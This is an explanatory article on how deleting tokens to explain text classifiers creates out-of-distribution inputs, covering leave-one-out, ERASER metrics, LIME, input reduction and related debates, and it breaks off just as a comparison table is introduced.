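# Out-of-distribution inputs created by deleting tokens from text

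## Why removing words gives a classifier unfamiliar inputs

A text classifier assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews. Many methods for explaining its decisions rely on erasure, which means removing one or more words from an input and recording how the output changes. If confidence in "positive" drops sharply when "great" is removed, "great" presumably mattered to the decision. The remaining text, called the reduced input, is often ungrammatical and seldom resembles the text the classifier was trained on. Researchers describe such an input as out-of-distribution (OOD). *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses the term for any input that does not come from the distribution of the model's training data or, for a fine-tuned model, of its fine-tuning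 data.

The problem affects many techniques. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed erasure as a general way to analyse neural networks that process language. By 2024, most attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction, relied on removing features in some form (Jumelet, 2024, *Finding Structure in Language Models*).

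### What the classifier has seen in training

Before a classifier processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The classifier assigns a probability to each class, and its confidence is the probability of the class it predicts. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the classifier cannot abstain. Given the string "is the and", a two-class sentiment model still divides its probability between positive and negative.

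In pretraining, the first of its two training stages, BERT learns to predict tokens in unlabelled text using the words on both sides. The text contains 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from English Wikipedia. The training procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random, and the model must predict the original token at each one. The procedure puts a special mask token at 80% of these positions and a random token at 10%, and leaves the original token at the remaining 10%. About 12% of the tokens BERT sees in pretraining are therefore masks. A model trained this way is called a masked language model.

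Fine-tuning then turns the language model into a classifier. Engineers add one output layer, feed the model labelled examples such as reviews marked positive or negative, and adjust all its parameters until its predictions fit the labels. These examples are complete sentences that normally don't contain the mask token. Devlin and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch between the two stages is a downside of their method. They leave some of the chosen positions unmasked to reduce it.

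Pretraining taught the model to predict the token behind a mask, but fine-tuning gave it no examples of how to classify the sentiment of a masked sentence, so the mask token may not act as a neutral blank. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left the mask token out of their comparison of erasure methods for this reason. A sentence with half its tokens masked is unusual even compared with the inputs used in pretraining.

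Jumelet writes that masked language models have since become less popular in research, partly because of the computation that fine-tuning requires. Many researchers now use written prompts to give tasks to causal language models, which predict each word from the words before it. But much of the evidence on erasure comes from BERT and related models.

### Removing one word

The simplest use of erasure is leave-one-out. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write it as follows, where x is the sentence, y is the class that the model predicts for the full sentence, and f(y | x) is the probability of that class:

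importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

A positive score means that confidence fell when the word was removed, and a negative score means that it rose. Scoring a sentence of n words takes n further runs of the model, one for each removed word, so long documents require a lot of computation.

Li and colleagues had used a slightly different measure, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, regardless of which label the model preferred. This measure shows whether a word helps the model to be right, and it proved useful for finding errors. One review in their data, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", has negative as its correct label. The word "revelatory" scored −0.90 because the model gave the correct label a higher likelihood without it.

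Both measures use the model's output for a sentence "without word i". Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, point out that this output has no exact definition, because a classifier cannot take an incomplete input. A removal operator is the rule for choosing a complete input to stand in for the incomplete one, such as closing the gap, inserting a mask token, or inserting a vector of zeros. Whatever the rule, the second term of the formula is the model's output on some other string, so the score depends on how the model handles that string.

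### Removing or keeping a set of words

Leave-one-out can miss words that do the same job. If a review contains both "superb" and "moving", taking out either one may change little, because the other still carries the verdict. Two further measures deal with whole sets of words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined them in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the evidence for each label. The measures are meant to test faithfulness, that is, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually relied on. With m(x) for the model's probability of its predicted class on the full input, and r for the tokens that the explanation calls important:

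comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the classifier's confidence falls when the important tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better, although the name suggests the opposite.

In this example with invented numbers, a classifier gives the review "The acting is superb and the story is moving" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an explanation picks out "superb" and "moving". The classifier gives "superb moving" alone 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. It gives "The acting is and the story is" 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. These scores would usually indicate a very good explanation. But nobody would write either reduced input as a review, and a reader couldn't tell from "The acting is and the story is" what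 the reviewer thought. The classifier still has to output a probability for it. If it had output 0.50 because the evidence was missing, comprehensiveness would have been 0.45. The other 0.10 may be due more to the broken sentence than to the missing adjectives.

DeYoung and colleagues average their scores over several set sizes, removing or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and report the same measures for randomly chosen tokens. On their film reviews, removing random tokens lowered confidence by 0.058 on average, compared with 0.187 for tokens chosen by LIME, a method described below. Keeping only random tokens lowered it by 0.330, compared with 0.093 for LIME's choice. The random figures give some idea of how far damage to the text can lower confidence by itself on a given dataset. They are an imperfect control because random tokens sometimes carry real evidence, and because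 the text is damaged in different places than when a method chooses the tokens.

Some of the benchmark's scores were also negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the sufficiency score for the tokens LIME selected was −0.154, meaning the model was more confident when it saw only those tokens than when it saw the whole input. The model was weak, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.471, and the full passages may have contained a lot of distracting text. Even so, a negative score is odd for a measure that people read as the adequacy of the evidence.

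### How much text each method removes

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) damages text over a much wider range. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain a single prediction of any classifier. It generates many versions of the input with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Each word's coefficient in that linear model is its attribution. LIME is still popular, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), despite documented instability across repeated runs.

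People often summarise LIME's sampling as deleting half the words. Half is only the average. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the default implementation does with a document of d distinct words:

1. It draws a number s between 1 and d, with every value equally likely.
2. It picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each, so that choosing "is" in the review above would remove it twice.
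3. It repeats this 5,000 times by default.

With ten distinct words, then, a sample that has lost one word is no more common than a sample that has lost all ten. LIME compensates by giving more weight to lightly damaged samples when it fits the linear model:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

Here ν, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls off, and its default value is 0.25. At that setting, a sample missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing three quarters has 0.14. Samples missing more than half their words get roughly a sixth of the total weight, enough to matter if the classifier's outputs on them are strange.

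Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can change the sign of an attribution. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. Their analysis concerns classifiers that use weighted word counts and ignore word order, so broken grammar cannot explain the change in sign. Deleting a word still changes the values of the remaining words in these classifiers, because the counts are rescaled to a fixed total length.

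The table compares the methods on a sentence of 20 distinct words, each a single token. For the two set-based measures, it uses the levels Hase and colleagues adopted (5%, 10%, 20% and 50%).

| Method | Words missing from each reduced input | Reduced inputs per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 20 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1, 2, 4 and 10 | 4 |
| Sufficiency | 19, 18, 16 and 10 | 4 |
| LIME | 1 to 20, on average 10.5 | 5,000 |

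A classifier that predicts well with one word missing may still predict erratically with 19 missing. Evidence that leave-one-out is safe on a model is therefore only weak evidence that sufficiency scores are safe on the same model.

### Lost information and unfamiliar form

Deleting even one word can make an input unfamiliar to a classifier. Suppose a classifier assigns "This movie is great" a 0.97 probability of being positive, and "This movie great" 0.88 (these numbers are also invented). Leave-one-out then attributes 0.09 to "is". The model may have used information from "is", or it may be less certain about any sentence without a verb, whatever its sentiment, because such sentences were rare in the fine-tuning data. The difference is 0.09 under either explanation or any mixture of the two. This ambiguity is a simple example of the OOD problem, although Hase and colleagues dispute that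 these are two separate causes when the model is already trained and fixed.

Kim and colleagues claimed in October 2020 to be the first to raise the problem for erasure in text. Harbecke and Alt had made much the same argument that April, in terms of how likely the reduced inputs are to occur in natural language.

Kim and colleagues' classifier rated "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a confidence of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with the padding token, a filler normally used to bring short sentences up to a common length, confidence fell to 0.890. When they replaced it with the word "a", confidence was 0.977. This suggests that the comma itself contributed almost nothing and that the padding token caused the larger drop. They picked this one sentence to illustrate their argument, so it shows that the effect can happen, but not how often.

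A hypothetical example in Harbecke and Alt shows how far the distortion could spread. Suppose a sentiment classifier treats every ungrammatical string as negative but correctly rates "It 's a masterpiece." as positive. Removing almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the prediction changes to negative and the missing word receives a high score, whether or not it had anything to do with sentiment. In a negative review, the prediction stays negative when a word is removed, so the words score close to zero, including the ones that condemn the film. If articles and punctuation score high in one class and almost every word scores near zero in the other, the classifier may have a similar flaw.

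Unfamiliar text does not always lower confidence by about the same amount, so one cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed allowance. Kim and colleagues expect confidence to fall because earlier work showed that neural networks tend to assign lower probabilities to out-of-distribution inputs. Feng and colleagues, however, describe neural models as overconfident outside their training distribution. In their experiments with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction holds, confidence often stayed high to the end. A reduced input can therefore make an irrelevant word look important, as with the comma, or hide the loss of a word that a human reader would need.

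## Confident predictions from a few leftover words

If importance scores are right, input reduction should leave the words the prediction depends on. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the final remnant was often only one or two words long. People who saw the remnants often could not tell what the answer was, but the models still gave it with high confidence.

### How input reduction works

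Each round has three steps:

1. Give every remaining word a leave-one-out score.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened text. If the prediction is the same, start another round. If it is different, put the word back and stop.

With exact scores, cutting an eleven-word question down to two words would take about 65 runs of the model, so Feng and colleagues use a faster approximation. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient gives the rate at which confidence changes as each of those numbers changes. The approximate score multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

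importance of word i ≈ eᵢ · ∂f(y | x) / ∂eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of word i, and f(y | x) is the model's confidence, as before. The result estimates how much confidence would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and confidence changed linearly with it. One forward and one backward pass score all the words. Deleting a word is not quite the same as setting its embedding to zero, but Feng and colleagues report that the approximation chose the same words to remove as an exhaustive search.

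The stopping rule depends only on the model's prediction, so confidence can fall along the way. The procedure never uses the correct label. When the lowest-scoring word has a negative score, deleting it raises confidence. Input reduction therefore tends to find short texts on which the model happens to be confident. High confidence on the leftover words is partly a result of this search, and is weak evidence of how confident the model is on short texts in general.

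To find the shortest possible remnants, Feng and colleagues add beam search, which follows several partly shortened versions of the text at once. Instead of always deleting the single least important word, it tries each of the k least important words, where

k = max(1, min(5, L − 3))

and L is the current number of words. A text of eight or more words has five candidates for deletion. The number then drops by one with each lost word, until a text of four words or fewer has only one. Beams wider than five gave similar results.

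### A question loses its words

SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, pairs each question with a paragraph, and the model must select the stretch that answers it. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question and required the model to keep selecting exactly the same stretch. In one example, the paragraph mentions that the Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model gives one confidence for where the answer starts and another for where it ends.

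| Question | Confidence in start | Confidence in end | Next word removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
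| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

Without "Broncos", the question could be about either team. The model still answers "Stanford University", and its confidence in the start of the answer rises slightly. That confidence falls by about half in the last row, when "Where" disappears, although Feng and colleagues describe it as high throughout. Removing "Where" at that stage affects the model's confidence far more than removing "Broncos" did at the beginning.

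In another example, the question is reduced to a single word. The paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla took money that John Jacob Astor had invested in a lighting system and spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Given "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answers "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Given only "did", it gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

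In both examples the paragraph stays whole, so the model still has plenty of normal text to work with, whereas a sentiment classifier whose review is cut to one word has only that word. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and a trivia task, but their detailed figures come from tasks with two inputs, only one of which they shortened.

### How people fared with the same remnants

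The other two tasks were SNLI and VQA. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Feng and colleagues shortened only the hypothesis. In VQA, a model answers a question about an image, and they shortened only the question. The models, typical of the time, were DrQA for SQuAD, BiMPM for SNLI and one called Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer for VQA. All three used recurrent networks, which process words in order, and none had BERT-style pretraining.

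Remnants averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence was slightly lower on the remnants than on the full inputs for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for VQA. In one SNLI example, the premise was "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted contradiction with a confidence of 0.977, which fell to 0.706 when the hypothesis was just "dancing". A reader would more naturally say that the premise entails "dancing".

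Feng and colleagues tested whether people could use the leftover words. They took 200 examples per task that the model had got right and showed the original inputs to one group of crowd workers and the reduced inputs to another. In a separate test, workers saw each original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting random words, and chose which shortened version they preferred. The SQuAD scores are F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The other scores are percentages.

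| Task | Human score, original | Human score, remnant | Preferred remnant to random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The models answered all of these examples correctly in both the original and reduced versions, because input reduction keeps the prediction fixed. The workers' scores fell sharply on SQuAD, VQA and the entailment examples, and on entailment they did worse than random guessing among three labels. The neutral score hardly changed, perhaps because "neutral" is also a reasonable answer when a hypothesis has lost most of its content. On contradictions, people were still right 60.60% of the time, so some of the reduced hypotheses must have kept useful information.

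Workers' preferences were close to fifty-fifty overall, though they leaned towards the reduced inputs on VQA and away from them on entailment. The words that input reduction had kept therefore looked hardly more sensible to most people than words kept at random.

### Overconfidence and unstable scores

Feng and colleagues offer two explanations, the main one being overconfidence. Standard training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct label of complete examples, but it doesn't teach the model to be unsure when an input supports no label. They compare the remnants to images of random noise that image classifiers confidently assign to a class. A remnant is a harder case than noise because it is only a few deletions away from a valid sentence.

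Feng and colleagues tested whether the overconfidence came from training for too long by running input reduction on versions of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data. The earlier versions gave similar results. They also doubt that the usual correction for overconfidence, which rescales all of a model's confidences to match its accuracy on a small held-out dataset, would help with these inputs. Their own remedy, further training that rewards uncertainty on remnants, made the remnants longer.

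The other explanation is that importance scores can change drastically when a word is removed. After input reduction deleted "contest" from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" was the most important word. After it deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important word, so input reduction deleted it next.

This instability helps explain why the final words differ from those that leave-one-out highlights in the full sentence. The models combine words in ways that make each word's score depend on the others, although a heatmap displays the scores as if they were separate contributions. The instability does not explain why confidence stays high after so many deletions, which Feng and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

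### Pretrained models leave equally short remnants

In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) tested the overconfidence explanation on two pretrained models, BERT and XLNet. Earlier studies had found that pretrained models are better calibrated, even on unfamiliar text, meaning that their confidence is closer to how often they are right. If poor calibration were the cause, these models should leave longer remnants or be less confident about them.

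SQuAD questions averaged 11.54 tokens. Their remnants averaged 2.32 tokens with BERT and 2.65 with XLNet, both pretrained models, compared with 2.04 with DrQA. Across six question-answering datasets, the averages for the two pretrained models ranged from 1.05 to 2.65 tokens. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident on the remnant than on the full question in 85% of cases. People still struggled with the remnants. In a test with 100 examples, they gave exactly the right answer to 82.3% of full questions, 32.0% of BERT's remnants and 17.0% of randomly shortened questions.

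Longpre and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence that poor calibration explains the problem. Their results show that pretraining doesn't fix it, but they are weaker evidence about calibration. A model can be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still be far too confident on single words. The 85% figure is also partly due to the search, which at each step deletes the word whose removal leaves confidence highest. Because a remnant must preserve the original answer, the model is right on remnants exactly as often as on full questions, so high confidence on them matches its accuracy. Its confidence on randomly shortened questions would be a better test, since its answers there are mostly wrong.

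Separate training runs also produce similar remnants. Longpre and colleagues trained ten models on SQuAD that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. For each pair of models, they measured overlap as the number of tokens the two remnants shared divided by the number of tokens in either. The average overlap was 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random words. Between BERT and XLNet it was 29.8%.

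They then tested whether remnants still work on models trained on other datasets. A model trained on SQuAD produced the remnants, and the other models answered them without training on SQuAD. The next table gives F1 scores for the BERT models on SQuAD questions.

| Training dataset | Full question | Remnant | Random words, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.74 | 87.74 | 26.42 |
| NewsQA | 78.16 | 61.32 | 22.78 |
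| Natural Questions | 75.28 | 55.15 | 23.28 |
| HotpotQA | 71.52 | 49.52 | 21.09 |
| TriviaQA | 54.64 | 34.25 | 15.21 |
| SearchQA | 40.25 | 24.84 | 11.92 |

The remnants recovered about 70% of the gap between random words and full questions for the model trained on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, and 46.6% on average over all combinations of datasets. If remnants worked only because of quirks in how people wrote SQuAD's questions, they should have helped the other models much less.

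Longpre and colleagues suggest that remnants may carry signals that help models answer questions in general, even though people cannot interpret them. As further evidence, they trained BERT models to be uncertain on remnants, and F1 on other datasets fell by 2.7 points on average, although the effect varied a lot between datasets.

The transfer may have a more ordinary explanation. In all six datasets, the answer is a stretch of text from a passage, and every model in the table started from the same pretrained BERT. A shared tendency, such as picking the name or date that a passage seems to be mainly about, would also transfer, and it would often give the right answer without the question.

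They report that 40% of SQuAD remnants were the empty string, which seems to support this reading because the model would have answered those questions from the passage alone. But that figure is hard to reconcile with the table. For those questions, the random version of the same length would also be empty and would produce the same answer. If the model did about as well on them as on the rest, they alone would bring its F1 on random words to about 35, well above the reported 26.42.

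### Are the remnants cues from the dataset?

A model might also make a confident prediction from a few leftover words because those words predict the label in the dataset. For instance, crowd workers may favour certain words when writing a sentence that contradicts a premise. A model can learn this pattern and use it instead of comparing the sentence with the premise.

Researchers look for such cues with partial-input baselines. They remove the same part of every example, train a new model on what is left, and test it on examples with the same part removed. On SNLI, the usual version is a hypothesis-only baseline, which leaves out the premise. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) reports 70.10% accuracy for a hypothesis-only model trained from BERT, compared with 88.28% for a model given both sentences. Guessing among the three labels would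 give about 33%, so the hypotheses must contain strong cues.

A model trained on both sentences doesn't necessarily rely on the cues in the hypothesis. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful partial-input baseline "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". The baseline had only hypotheses to learn from, whereas the model in input reduction learned from complete pairs and sees a shortened hypothesis only at test time. Feng and colleagues pointed out this difference in 2018 and still attributed their results mainly to poor uncertainty estimates.

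A baseline that fails doesn't rule out cues either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrated this with an artificial version of SNLI. They copied every example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can then do no better than chance, while a model that also sees the premise can score 100% without understanding anything.

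They found a milder version of the same problem in the real dataset. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.10% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one of those errors, the premise described a boy smiling at a camera and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, but with "camera" added, the model correctly predicted contradiction. The most similar training examples also paired a camera in the premise with a crying child in the hypothesis, and were labeled contradiction.

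An SNLI remnant is likewise a word or two alongside a complete premise, so the cue may combine the leftover word with something in the premise. A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect such a combination. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution*, the more direct test is to try the model on new examples that break the suspected cue. For the remnant "dancing", one could pair the word with many premises in which people are dancing. If the model predicts contradiction for most of them, the word itself is probably the cue.

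Large language models can answer some multiple-choice questions when they see only the answer choices. They may be choosing the odd one out, which is a shortcut, or inferring the question from the choices. To distinguish between the two, *BenchMarker* (2026) asks models to guess the missing question as well as the answer, and a judge model checks whether the guess matches the real question.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models often use the same strategies in their written reasoning when they see the whole question as when they see only the choices.

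DrQA may have done something similar with the word "did". The paragraph about Tesla is mostly about what happened to the money, so the most likely question about it has the same answer as the real one. If so, DrQA was guessing based on typical questions, and models trained on other datasets could do the same.

### A model that can answer "unanswerable"

The models in these experiments could not decline a question. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) studies models that can output "unanswerable". They were trained on VizWiz, a dataset of questions about photographs taken by blind people. "Unanswerable" is a possible output because many of the questions have no answer, either because the photograph is unsuitable or because the question is irrelevant.

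On complete questions, the Pythia model was 53% accurate and answered "unanswerable" 58% of the time. When Halbe removed the less important words until about half of each question was gone, "unanswerable" rose to 72% of answers and accuracy fell to about 46%. Halbe takes this as a sign of robustness. Having "unanswerable" as an option seems to make a difference, but VizWiz also differs from the earlier VQA data in many other ways, and the model already gave that answer to most of the complete questions.

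Pythia also answered "unanswerable" when no information was missing. Halbe added a harmless opening to the complete questions, roughly a request for the answer in few words, and the share of "unanswerable" answers rose to 97%. Pythia apparently gave this answer to unfamiliar wording in general, as well as to questions that had lost their content. Counting these answers as evidence that a deleted word was necessary could therefore be misleading. With an empty question, accuracy was still 35.43%, presumably because "unanswerable" is so often correct in this dataset.

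### Shortened prompts for large language models

Few studies seem to have directly repeated the 2018 experiments on models from 2025 and 2026. Most recent work instead removes words from prompts to save computation or improve accuracy. In few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples followed by a new case for the model to handle, these studies shorten the examples and leave the new case whole. They therefore test whether a model can follow damaged examples, not whether it is overconfident about a damaged input.

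The recent work closest to input reduction is *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026). The researchers started with a worked example that shows how to turn programming requests into logical formulas, and deleted pieces of it for as long as the model's output on two test cases stayed the same. Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they could remove 65.3% of the characters on average. One run with Llama-3.3-70B removed 87.3% and left about 29 tokens. The remaining text was mostly labels and logical structure, while ordinary prose tended to be deleted.

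These remnants also transferred to other models, though unevenly. Alfageeh and colleagues gave each model the prompts shortened for the other five. With random sampling turned off, 22 of the 30 combinations produced output in a valid form, but only eight fully matched the results from the complete prompt. The prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the other models. The study covered a single prompt and did not measure the models' confidence or whether people could follow the remnants.

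Deleting text from the examples in a prompt can even improve accuracy. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, searched for deletions that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct better at six classification tasks. They started from prompts with one worked example per class and removed about half the text, which raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 77.5%. The resulting prompts looked like gibberish, although the class labels often remained. Unlike input reduction, this search favored deletions that led to correct answers, so it could remove text that had been lowering accuracy.

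Wang and colleagues found that existing attribution methods could not reliably identify which tokens to delete, so they used a search instead. Attribution may work better when fewer tokens are deleted. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) used attribution scores from a small BERT model to shorten prompts by 20%, with little loss in performance for most of the models tested on four tasks.

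## What a prediction on a damaged sentence can tell you

Unfamiliar inputs are not a problem when an erasure test is meant to show how a classifier handles broken sentences, but they may lead to a wrong answer when the test is meant to show which words mattered in the complete sentence. Researchers disagree about what exactly goes wrong in the second case, and therefore about whether it needs fixing.

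### Distribution shift or lost information

The argument that Hase and colleagues consider most concrete comes from work on images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) starts from the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. Inputs with missing parts break that assumption, so performance may fall either because information was lost or because the input is unfamiliar.

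Replacing a random 90% of each ImageNet photograph with a constant average colour cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from 76.68% to 0.5%. New models trained from scratch on images with the same damage reached 63.53% on damaged test images. The remaining tenth of each image therefore still held most of the information a classifier needs, but the original model could not use it.

This effect is probably not the same size in text. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so an image can lose most of its pixels and stay recognisable, but a review that loses 90% of its words may well no longer show whether it was positive or negative. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the importance scores.

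This limitation matters in a smaller experiment that Hooker and colleagues ran on artificial data. Only 4 of the 16 features contained any information about the label, and they removed the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, but when they did, it held until they began removing the informative features. They don't treat the early fall as evidence that the first features removed were informative.

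Their formula for the data suggests a different reading. All 16 features contain the same random noise, which is much larger than the signal, so a model can use the twelve uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other four. Suppose that feature A is signal plus noise and feature B is the noise alone. A model that computes A − B recovers the signal, so it depends on B even though B alone contains no information about the label. The original model probably relied on the features that Hooker and colleagues call uninformative. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features, because each contains it in a different proportion. The test without retraining therefore measured which features the original model relied on, whereas retraining measured what information the data contained.

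Training never taught the model what to output for sentences with deleted tokens, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes its behaviour on such inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation". The model still produces an output, and for some purposes that output is what we need to measure.

### One trained model has one answer

Hase and colleagues reply that there is no ambiguity about a single trained model. If someone replaces words and the output changes, the replacement caused the change. Asking what the model would have predicted if the reduced input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

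Their own objection is that readers can misinterpret the scores. They call this problem social misalignment, a term from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is socially misaligned when it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

Jacovi and Goldberg developed the idea for classifiers with two parts, a selector that picks some words from the text and a predictor that receives only those words. The selected words are therefore a faithful explanation in a narrow sense. But the selector may already have determined the label and picked words that lead the predictor to it. It could even encode the label in the positions of the words. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the positions alone, and for one such system it predicted the decision correctly on 69.11% of film reviews, compared with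 50% by chance. They note that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions, only that nothing prevents it.

According to Hase and colleagues, people expect a word's importance score to reflect what the model learned about that word from its data, not the random seed or the model's prior (its tendencies before it learns from the labelled examples). On unfamiliar inputs, the seed and the prior can both affect the score a great deal.

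Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with the mask token. Because each input is a single word, this always leaves a lone mask, which never appeared in the labelled data. Every score therefore depends on an output the model could not have learned from those data. The invented numbers below show the effect for two classifiers that agree on every word in the dictionary but give the mask different probabilities of being positive.

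| Word | Confidence in its correct class | Score if the mask is 0.50 positive | Score if the mask is 0.80 positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| pleasant | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| awful | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

"Great" and "awful" look equally important with the first classifier, but "awful" scores more than four times as high with the second. The two positive words stay in the same order because the same number is subtracted from both. In a full sentence, each masked version has its own output, so the order can change too.

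*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its definition of faithfulness. Attribution scores must predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance, and if the intervention is masking, the model must have been trained on masked contexts. By this definition, masking cannot faithfully explain an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, however well the scores match its outputs.

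The argument from social misalignment depends on a claim about readers, but Hase and colleagues did not test that claim on any readers. They have in mind a typical person who has heard that these explanations identify "important" features. Jacovi and Goldberg stress that expectations depend heavily on the task and on the explanation's purpose. The score does not mislead a reader who knows that it is the difference between two outputs and wants exactly that.

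There is some evidence that seeds affect explanations. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reported that explanations of language models varied from seed to seed. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compared the explanations of two classifiers that were identical except for their starting weights. *More Than Words* (2021) applied this kind of test to BERT models of film reviews, using SHAP, a method that also scores parts of a text by removing them. The top quarter of sentences was identical for both models in 53% of cases, so the explanations differed at least partly in the other 47%, even though the models were functionally equivalent.

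Two models can reach the same prediction by relying on different words, in which case their explanations should differ, so these results don't show that unfamiliar inputs cause the differences. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tunes 200 models that differ only in their seed and explains texts on which the models agree. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network without damaging the input. This design could help separate the two causes, because running erasure on the same models would show how much variation the damaged inputs add. Hase and colleagues leave measuring the size of the seed's influence to future work.

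### Odd behaviour as a finding about the model

Feng and colleagues consider a strange prediction on a sentence with missing words informative in itself. When leave-one-out gives "Broncos" a low score in their Super Bowl question, they call this "not a failure of the interpretation method but of the model itself". The low score shows that the model makes too little use of the word. Retraining the model to handle missing words might remove the defect that the test found.

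They also note that leave-one-out can expose neglect only if it shows after a single deletion. When the strange behaviour starts after several deletions, finding it requires input reduction, which they recommend as a stress test.

Outputs on unfamiliar text don't seem to come mostly from the seed, so they can be worth studying. Feng and colleagues gave 50 shortened SNLI hypotheses from each class to a model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time. Longpre and colleagues found that remnants from models with different seeds shared many of their words. The training data evidently influence predictions on remnants too, which somewhat weakens the objection from social misalignment but doesn't remove it. Input reduction searches for remnants that preserve a prediction, and these may be more predictable than the reduced inputs an ordinary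 explanation uses.

### Errors can run in either direction

Judging whether a score is too high or too low requires a baseline. The baseline in the table below is an imaginary classifier that treats a gap purely as missing information. The table compares its scores with those of classifiers that respond to broken text in various ways. All the numbers are invented, and each classifier starts with a confidence of 0.96 in the correct label.

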